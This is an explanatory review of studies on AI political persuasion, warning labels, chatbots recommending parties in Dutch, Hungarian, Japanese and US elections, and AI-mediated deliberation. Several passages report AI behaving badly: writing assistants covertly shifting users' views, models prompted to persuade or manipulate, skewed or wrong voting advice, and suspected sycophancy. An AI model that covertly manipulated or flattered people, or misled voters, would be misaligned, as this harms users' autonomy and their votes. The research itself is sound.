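Warning people beforehand might protect them from picking up a slant while they look for facts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a notice of a few sentences explaining that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. A chatbot then argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle. In one study, 1,992 Americans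 discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

Across the two studies, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (plausible range 37 to 60), or about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In the second study, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this made no clear difference. General trust in AI barely changed. These results are encouraging for a protection that requires almost no resources, although the effect of the general notice on its own fell just short of statistical significance in the second study.

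DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings about political bias. They looked for Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of 2,144 people then discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens:

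- a blank waiting screen;
- a notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and are not a definitive source on contested issues;
- a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party the person opposed;
- the same warning, with facts and a photograph linking Sam Altman of OpenAI to that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by

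(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28 percent.

The plain partisan warning reduced it by 23 percent. Among people who had strongly held the belief, 34.4 percent of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who saw the strongest warning. The transcripts show that these people stayed engaged, and wrote and argued more.

The even-handed notice had no detectable effect, which seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result. The difference may come from the wording, since one notice described a flaw that designers were trying to fix, while the other said that the chatbot might have a motive. People may resist a chatbot more when they suspect a motive than when they suspect a flaw. The topics also differed, and the economists' view rested on evidence that people could find convincing whatever they thought of the messenger. No experiment has compared the two notices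 directly.

### When the slanted assistant is helping with a task

In both of these studies the chatbot argued openly for a position. Warnings have worked less well against a slanted assistant that helps with another task, such as writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that slanted writing suggestions changed people's views of social media. Some of the same researchers then tested a remedy in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). They had 2,582 people write about public issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences.

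*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the first experiment, the suggestions shifted users' opinions on standardised school tests by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so some of the influence seems to come from writing alongside the assistant.

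The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified food and fracking. The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift in their views, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Most users had thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

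A warning may fail here because people experience the argument as their own. Someone who has just written three paragraphs in favour of fracking may conclude that she must support it, or may have those arguments fresh in her mind. Dolan reports that the experiments could not show which explanation is right. The team now wonders whether a warning works only if it appears next to each slanted suggestion. This matters for legislators' offices, where staff use chatbots to draft speeches and letters as well as to answer questions.

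Warnings work better when people can check the advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had people sort invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours was more common. An AI system gave advice that was systematically wrong on some samples. Students who read that it was wrong 20 percent of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80 percent of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but even people who saw the warning made more mistakes than people who worked without the AI.

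These participants could see the colours for themselves. A councillor reading a summary of research on rents can't check it that way, and knowing that the summary may be politically slanted doesn't tell her what it left out.

### Labels on AI-written text

A label is a weaker measure than a warning, because it tells readers only that a machine wrote the text. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rules. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested how labels affect the persuasiveness of political arguments in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy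 expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Most people believed the label they saw. The gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more. So a label could have reduced persuasion by up to about 18 percent without the experiment detecting it, but a reduction of half, like the one Orchinik and Rand found, is very unlikely.

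The word "expert" may have cancelled out some distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues also collected their data in July 2024 and chose policies that few people had firm views on. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

Earlier experiments had suggested a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments with an AI label to be less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. The results may differ because Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, which people can do even after rating a text as unconvincing. Labels do seem to work on images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports that labels reduced belief in what an AI-generated image implied, by 0.21 SD in one experiment and 0.25 SD in another. This may be because a picture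 is photographic evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it.

A legislator who opens a chatbot already knows that a machine is answering. She may not know that AI wrote a text she receives from an aide or a lobbyist. She could learn this from a label, but on this evidence the label would hardly change how much the text persuades her.

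### What a warning costs

The warning that reduced persuasion by 28 percent made people less receptive to accurate information, so they kept more of their mistaken beliefs, at least by the standard of mainstream economics. The chatbot had instructions to stay truthful, although a few of the six beliefs involve judgement as well as fact, such as whether a government in difficulty should cut spending as a household would.

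An invented example shows when a warning is worth this drawback. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions for a legislator. Its advice is sound on 80 of them, moving her 10 points towards a better-informed view each time, and slanted on the other 20, moving her 10 points away each time. The net gain is 800 − 200 = 600 points. A warning that halves her response to all the advice, sound or slanted, reduces the gain to 300.

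A warning would help her only if it reduced the effect of slanted advice more than four times as much as the effect of sound advice. If it cut the effect of slanted advice by 48 percent, it would have to cut the effect of sound advice by less than 12 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison's 28 percent is well above that, though it comes from a different warning. Orchinik and Rand did not test their notice on an accurate, balanced adviser, which they name as a question for future work, so it is not yet known whether the notice makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade.

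People can also use doubts about an adviser as an excuse to ignore it. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026) found that people expected an automated fact-checker to be right about 70 percent of the time, and argues that this was low enough for them to dismiss corrections they disliked. How much people still believed the misinformation after a correction depended strongly on their earlier position.

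Politicians can deliberately supply such an excuse. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and authentic photographs to make the same model look hostile to either party. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticised their party. Both messages worked by selecting facts, as a slanted adviser does. Trump and Elon Musk already describe leading models as "woke", and some left-wing activists are urging people to stop using ChatGPT.

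An assembly with a custom model of the kind Špecián proposes would be vulnerable to the same tactic. If the majority had set the model's ground rules, the opposition could truthfully say so. Members who disliked an accurate estimate of their bill's cost would then have a reason to ignore it. The strongest warning also reduced support by 0.24 SD for politicians using AI to gather policy information, so voters might punish members who relied on the model even when it was right.

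A warning about a model's overall lean can also mislead. A conservative member who hears that Mistral Nemo leans left would be suspicious of it on every subject, including gun control and policing, where its survey answers leaned right. She might take a conservative answer from a supposedly liberal model as especially strong evidence. A notice that gave the model's lean on each topic would avoid this mistake, but someone would have to test every new version of the model and persuade both parties to accept the results.

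## Chatbots asked how to vote

Some voters ask a chatbot which party or candidate to choose, but more ask it for facts about an election. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer wanted help with how to vote (12 percent) or with deciding whom to vote for (10 percent).

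Elections make up a much smaller share of chatbot conversations, 0.7 percent on the platform that Velez and colleagues ran. This is compatible with the poll, which counts people rather than conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 150 conversations in the two months before an election, and 21 of them ask about a candidate in two conversations each. That makes 42 conversations out of 15,000, or 0.28 percent. The poll also includes people who only planned to ask. The share of people matters more for the result of an election, since a single answer the evening before may settle someone's vote.

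Polls also disagree, largely because their questions are worded differently. In a June 2026 poll described in the newsletter Anchor Change, 9 percent of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, which could include a polling station's opening hours. Most voters who consult AI may be using the same chatbot. The marketing company Evertune reports in *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* that 70 to 85 percent of the people in its data who asked about the two main parties or the midterms did so on ChatGPT.

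### Two parties for most Dutch voters

Eight days before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. Its press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), describes a comparison of four chatbots with two online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Users of these aids say whether they agree with a list of statements, and the program counts how often each party has taken the same position, a result anyone can check by hand.

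The authority wrote profiles of typical voters for each party in parliament and gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, which is made by the French company Mistral. For each profile, the authority asked the chatbots which three parties fitted best. Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. Euronews (2025) gives 200 for each party, and Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total.

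In more than 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. One chatbot put one of these two first in over 80 percent of cases. Some parties, including the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to de León, Votta and colleagues.

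The press release doesn't give an overall error rate, but a minimum can be worked out. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If each had the same number of profiles, PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA voters made up 2 in 15 profiles, or about 13 percent. Even if the chatbots got all of those right, at least 43 of every 100 first choices were wrong, because they named one of these two parties for a profile that belonged to another.

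The authority said the bias was not deliberate and came from the way chatbots work (The Jakarta Post, 2025). The PVV was leading the polls at the time and GroenLinks-PvdA was among its closest rivals, so the models may have named the party on each wing that appeared most in their data. This can't fully explain the bias, because the CDA was also close behind in the polls.

A smaller test in Hungary found a different pattern of errors. *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, by Eva Simon, describes how the civil liberties group Liberties wrote five sets of beliefs, each exactly matching one party in the 2026 parliamentary election. The group gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times for each of two types of question. The chatbots usually recognised supporters of Fidesz, then the governing party, but often matched supporters of Tisza with other parties. Tisza later won two thirds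 of the seats. It had become prominent only in 2024, so the models may have learned little about it in training, though the test couldn't show this. Answers to the same question also varied between tries. Both chatbots often said they could not tell people how to vote, but then ranked the parties.

### Japan's left-leaning profiles

The most detailed test took place in the last week before Japan's snap election of 8 February 2026, when voters had less than two weeks of campaigning to compare eleven parties. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, sent 36,300 questions from invented voters to five models with web search. The five included the same Grok model twice, once with ordinary web search and once with posts from X as well.

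Each question gave the voter's sex, region, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Most also gave one opinion, such as support for nuclear power, as the policy that mattered most to the voter. There were 12 issues with a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each, plus a version with no opinion, which makes 25 versions. The daily set for each model was therefore

2 sexes × 2 types of area × 11 regions × 25 versions = 1,100 questions.

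The model had to search the web and name one party for the proportional ballot, on which people vote for a party instead of a person. Every combination appeared equally often, so the researchers could measure an opinion's effect by comparing answers with and without it.

Opinions had a very large effect on the models' recommendations, while sex, region and type of area made little difference. When given no opinion, the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party in 0 to 7 percent of cases. The table shows how many percentage points each left-leaning opinion added to that share. Grok's figures are from tests in which it searched the web but not X.

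| Opinion in the profile | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politicians | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 |
| Spend on welfare, not more on defence | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 |
| Replace nuclear power with renewables | 75 | 28 | 32 | 91 |
| Build closer relations with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 |
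| Abolish the sales tax on food | 5 | −7 | 6 | −2 |
| Admit more foreign workers | 1 | −7 | 6 | −1 |

The Communist Party was never the only party that matched a voter's opinion. On every issue where it took a left-leaning position, at least one other party held the same view, most often the small Social Democratic Party. The Communists had told a newspaper that they neither supported nor opposed closer relations with China, yet two models recommended them by large margins to voters who wanted closer relations. Each profile contained only one opinion, so no single answer was correct, but a fair adviser would have spread its recommendations over several parties or asked for more opinions.

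The paper's title is somewhat stronger than the table supports. The opinions on food tax and foreign workers hardly helped the Communists, and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party to voters who wanted more foreign workers. Right-leaning opinions had a similar effect in the other direction on some issues. For example, support for amending the constitution raised the Liberal Democrats' share by 50 to 68 points.

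In March 2026 the researchers repeated the test with four stronger models: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When the models could search the web, adding a left-leaning opinion to a profile raised the Communist share by 39 to 60 points on average. These figures are rough, because only four of the 100 profiles given to each model contained no opinion. Without web search, Claude refused to advise any of the four voters whose profiles contained no opinion, but it never refused one who had stated an opinion. A policy of not telling people how to vote may therefore fail once they mention an issue.

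### How an open website could become a recommendation

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the models' pull towards the Communists to which pages the models could access. A model with web search turns the user's question into search terms, fetches some of the resulting pages, and adds their text to the question before replying. Major Japanese newspapers try to keep AI programs out with robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors should not read, but the Communist Party's website is fully open. It includes *Akahata*, the party's daily newspaper, which has a masthead, news reports and signed editorials like any other paper.

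When a voter writes that the pacifist constitution must stay, the search may therefore return several *Akahata* articles that agree, and little independent reporting on other parties with the same position. The model summarises these results, which makes the Communist Party look like the obvious choice.

Several findings support this account. The party's website was the second or third most cited site in replies from both versions of Grok, and one of the top two for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42 percent of its replies. The researchers also had models label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models almost always recognised newspapers and broadcasters as news, but they sometimes gave party pages the same label. *Akahata* is hard to classify because it is both a newspaper and a party organ.

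Other results in the same paper suggest that retrieval is only part of the cause. Grok relied on newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet it had some of the strongest leanings towards the Communists. Its most-used source when it searched only the web was the business daily *Nikkei*. When the researchers turned web search off, the effect weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in GPT-4o Mini or Grok. It stayed about the same in GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. An open website is also easy to collect for pre-training, so the models may have been trained on *Akahata* long before the election. The experiment can't separate that explanation from other slants left by training.

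The comparison between the two versions of Grok best isolates the effect of changing sources in the study, and that effect was small. Adding posts from X lowered the Communists' share by 1.0 percentage point and raised that of Reiwa, a smaller left-wing party, by 1.9. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* overstates the evidence when it attributes the Japanese results to which sources the models can access. Researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions with *Akahata* removed from its search results, or with the newspapers unblocked, to show that.

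Even so, unequal access is a real problem, and it affects legislators as well as voters. A legislator's AI assistant that searches the web can read a lobby group's free briefing but perhaps not a newspaper's paywalled investigation of that group. Stanford APARC lists some remedies, including machine-readable public databases of party positions and agreements that give AI companies access to news. A database would help answer questions about what parties promise, but it would help less with questions about whether those promises make sense, which independent reporting answers.

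### Campaigns that write for chatbots

If chatbots repeat what they retrieve, campaigns have a reason to publish pages for chatbots to find. Marketing firms already sell this service to companies as "generative engine optimisation", and Evertune titled its report on the midterms *Winning the AI Vote*. There is little evidence so far on whether such optimisation works in politics.

Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races in the midterms (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Of nearly 1.6 million citations, 17 percent went to local and regional news, 10.8 percent to national news and 4.6 percent to campaign websites. In October the services began citing social media much less, and campaign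 websites then received about two and a half times as many citations as all social platforms combined.

A campaign might gain more by influencing what voters ask. The researchers also asked chatbots questions based on common attacks on Democratic candidates. For these questions, the share of citations that went to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent, while the share for local news rose to 31 percent and the share for partisan outlets rose to 8.3 percent. A party that gets people to ask about a scandal can change which sources a chatbot cites without altering the chatbot. The study did not include similar attacks on Republicans, so it can't show whether the effect is the same for both parties.

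Chatbots can also draw on false pages. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots to write voter guides for an address in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. They found that errors often came from cited websites that were themselves wrong and appeared to have been made with AI. These sites may not have had a political purpose, but a campaign could just as easily publish one to plant a claim about a little-known opponent, and in a local race few other pages may contradict it.

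### Wrong deadlines before the American midterms

Advice on how to vote is easier to grade than advice on whom to vote for, because each state publishes its rules. In an October sample from the same American study, 13.9 percent of answers about voting procedures stated something outdated or wrong. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. They took their questions word for word from Google's most common suggested searches, so the questions resemble what people ask a search engine, but people may phrase their questions differently for a chatbot.

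On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. The services refused, failed or gave no answer on 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

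McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, asked the companies about these results for the American broadcaster NPR. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the public website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots, when pressed, listed candidates to vote for.

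Other studies report much higher error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of election answers in a test by the company Forum AI contained at least one factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which almost a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An answer that omits an identification requirement fails a test of completeness but may pass one that checks only what the chatbot stated. The questions also differed in difficulty. Matching an address to its congressional district is hard, and the chatbots that Schaul and Duncan tested failed to do so 48 percent of the time.

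If each of the 12 percent of adults who wanted AI's help with how to vote asked one question, and 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead, roughly 7 adults in 1,000 would have received such an answer. The real figure is probably lower, because most people seem to use ChatGPT, which made fewer errors than average, and because some would check the answer. Still, that is a large number of people to expose to a wrong deadline, and someone who misses a deadline certainly loses the vote, while a shift in opinion may not change it.

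### British trials of chatbots against web search

Judging whether chatbots leave people worse informed requires comparing them with the sources people would otherwise use, which also contain errors. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made that comparison in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They first surveyed 2,499 adults in the days after the British election of July 2024. About 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used one to research politics and current affairs before the election. When the researchers asked instead about sources of political information, only 9 percent of people named chatbots.

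Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 87 percent considered them accurate and 47 percent thought chatbots had influenced their perspective. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not check the answers people had received.

In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. On the topics they had researched, people believed more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, and the gain was nearly the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. Chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

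In the researchers' statistical model, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search increased that gain by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The trial rules out serious harm to political knowledge under these conditions, but not a moderate disadvantage.

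British participants in the trial moved towards progressive views after researching a topic, about as far with a search engine as with a chatbot. A leftward shift after a conversation with a model therefore doesn't prove that the model is slanted. Facts on these topics, or the way the web presents them, may have the same effect. Aldahoul and colleagues could not test this because they compared a chatbot only with no advice.

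In separate trials with another 1,711 people, some used a version of GPT-4o instructed either to persuade them or to support whatever they already believed. Neither instruction affected their knowledge or views on average. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants changed their minds after talking with GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side and the supportive version for whatever each person believed, so opposite shifts would largely cancel out in the average.

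The British result is reassuring about well-known national issues, which were well covered in the models' training data. It is less informative about registration deadlines or small parties, where the American and European tests found most of the trouble. The trial also used 2024 models and did not study newer chatbots that search the web. A city councillor who asks about last month's change to a state housing rule faces much the same problem as the voter in Michigan, because the answer is local and recent, and she may have only a few web pages to check it against.

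## Language models set against deliberative polls and used as mediators

The question of whether to tax wealth, unlike a question about a registration deadline, has no correct answer, and whether a change of mind about it is welcome depends on how it came about. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) describe three worries about a chatbot's influence. It may favour one political side, have no connection to the truth, or bypass people's own judgement. They chose the deliberative poll as their standard because it changes opinions while largely avoiding all three.

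### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 such polls. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens on a set of proposals. The participants then receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards they answer the same survey questions again. The change in their average answer estimates how public opinion would shift if everyone had the time and information to think the proposals over.

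Deliberative polls suit researchers who need a neutral standard, because people who disagree about a wealth tax can still agree that the procedure was fair. But they are expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that the need for trained facilitators, venues and payments limits even well-funded polls to a few hundred people. If a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot had a similar effect, far more people could benefit.

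### Comparing conversations with polls

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. More than half of the proposals concern the behaviour of chatbots, and the rest cover taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. One proposal, a cash grant of $1,000 a month for every adult, is close to the basic income that Velez and colleagues used in their eight-week experiment. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the researchers preferred recent polls on subjects that had not changed much since, even if they were not the most pressing. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed.

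The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each a random topic. People rated the proposals on that topic from 0 to 10, talked with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic. The rest talked about travel as a control group, because simply using a chatbot might change what people think about chatbots. In the policy conversations, the researchers' only instruction to the models was not to reveal their name or maker, so the experiment measured their ordinary behaviour. Participants sent an average of 6.6 messages in ten minutes.

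For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far the average rating moved after the conversations and compared this with the change in the poll. The table illustrates the method with three invented proposals and three invented chatbots. The figures are changes in average support on the scale of 0 to 10.

| Invented proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
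| Free city buses | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| A tax on second homes | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fines for not voting | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Correlation with the poll | | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.97 |

Chatbot A moves people less than the poll did but in a similar pattern, so the correlation is close to its maximum of 1. Chatbot C has nearly the reverse pattern. Chatbot B's changes equal chatbot A's plus half a point on every proposal. Its correlation is the same as chatbot A's, even though chatbot B raises support for fines and the poll lowered it. A high correlation shows that the chatbot's largest gains came where the poll's did, but it may not reveal a general push in one direction.

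### What the six models did to opinions

The changes after the real conversations resembled those in the polls. If there were no true relationship, a match at least this close would occur about 2 percent of the time for the proposals on American politics and 1 percent for those on chatbots. The travel conversations produced no detectable match. The relationship also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. However, some proposals are nearly the same, such as three that recommend ranked-choice voting for local, state and congressional elections, so the comparison covers fewer than 65 separate questions.

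About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings of a proposal moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 on chatbots. These figures overstate the chatbots' influence, since people asked the same question twice often give slightly different answers anyway.

Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the six models in how they changed opinions, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. The lack of a reliable difference would fit the evidence that models share errors and leanings. It is weak evidence, though, because each combination of the 12 topics and six models had only about 43 people discussing policy, too few to detect a moderate difference.

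Opinions converged in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and was practically unchanged (up 0.03) after the conversations. The spread of opinions (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, but the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel group, so the chatbots may not have caused it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbots were more sycophantic than a political opponent would be, though their data don't confirm this. People in a private chatbot conversation also don't meet another person who disagrees with them, as they do in a poll, and that alone might explain the difference.

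### Whether matching a poll makes influence legitimate

The people who write the briefing materials for a deliberative poll decide which facts come first, as the adviser on the coal plant had to, and which experts to invite. If a briefing leaned one way, a chatbot with the same lean would score better. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can make these choices neutrally. The problem is most obvious for the proposals about chatbots, which come from a Meta community forum. Meta makes Llama, one of the six models, and has an interest in what the public concludes about such products.

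Even if a deliberative poll were flawless, a chatbot that shifted opinion in the same direction would not necessarily have done so legitimately. Suppose a chatbot invents a study showing that free buses pay for themselves. Its users become more favourable to free buses, as the poll's participants did, so the invention improves the chatbot's score for agreement with the poll. A chatbot instructed to argue for whatever the polls had favoured might do better still. People accept a deliberative poll partly because opponents are in the room and can object to a false or one-sided claim, and matching the poll's result does not provide that safeguard.

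A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, since a model may draw on evidence that appeared after the poll or explain a proposal better than the briefing did. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining large differences one by one, especially where a change in opinion would benefit the model's maker, and they advise against training models to match the polls. Used this way, the benchmark flags possible problems, and a good score is mildly reassuring.

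The experiment also had no comparison group like the search-engine group in the British trial, so some of the match with the polls may come from facts that any decent source would have supplied. The polls and the experiment were both American, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

### The Habermas Machine

An LLM can also help people deliberate with one another instead of discussing politics with each of them alone. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, a Google DeepMind team (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) described the system and tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom.

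A group of about five people receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other directly. Each privately writes an opinion, about 65 words on average, and one language model uses these to draft 16 possible group statements. A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the 16. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, using a method that always picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. It repeats the process to produce several winners, which the participants rank themselves.

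Participants then write criticisms of the statement they ranked highest. The machine drafts new versions that take the criticisms into account, and the group ranks those too. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. People preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a further experiment, revisions that used the criticisms did better than revisions that ignored them, so people weren't simply favouring the statement they had worked on longer.

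To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs with some training and the promise of a bonus, and professionals might have done better. The comparison also left out the criticism stage. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The article's summary still lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, perhaps because the panel thought its statements less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion. The researchers put more weight on speed, since the machine writes a statement in seconds and a person takes several minutes.

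### Did people's views converge?

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. A group of five that splits three to two has an agreement of 60 − 40 = 20 points, and a unanimous group has 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change among other people who read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement.

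Mediation therefore seems to have done more than exposure to other views to bring opinions together. The mediator may not need to be a machine, because opinions also converged in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. But participants reported no change in their opinion after 60 percent of rounds, and said they had come closer to the group's opinion after 30 percent.

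On average, people moved towards the side that was larger at the start. Initial majorities grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and initial minorities in 20 to 26 percent. This could mean that the majority had the better arguments, or that a fluent statement of what the group thinks puts pressure on those who disagree. The experiment can't separate these explanations, though Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants almost never said they felt unwanted pressure.

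The 2024 team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Separate groups may move the same way because they found the same good reasons, or because the AI was biased the same way in all of them. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards the side that their statements favoured, and found no significant relationship. They concluded that AI bias did not cause the changes, but the test cannot show this because it measured only where a statement fell between agreeing and disagreeing. It would miss a statement that took a moderate position but left out the best argument on one side.

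AI can also improve a discussion without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a heated online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions stayed the same. Improving the conversation is a safer aim for a public body that doesn't want its software to influence the outcome.

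### Objections and reluctant participants

The choice of agreement as a goal has drawn criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics, including Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the training data, the target and the method of counting votes each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the machine, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

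The machine's designers reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example by naming what the group accepts and where it remains divided. This answers only part of the criticism, because the machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, and a vague statement that offends nobody may still beat a precise one that sets out the conflict. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that large groups might get short, bland statements with little content.

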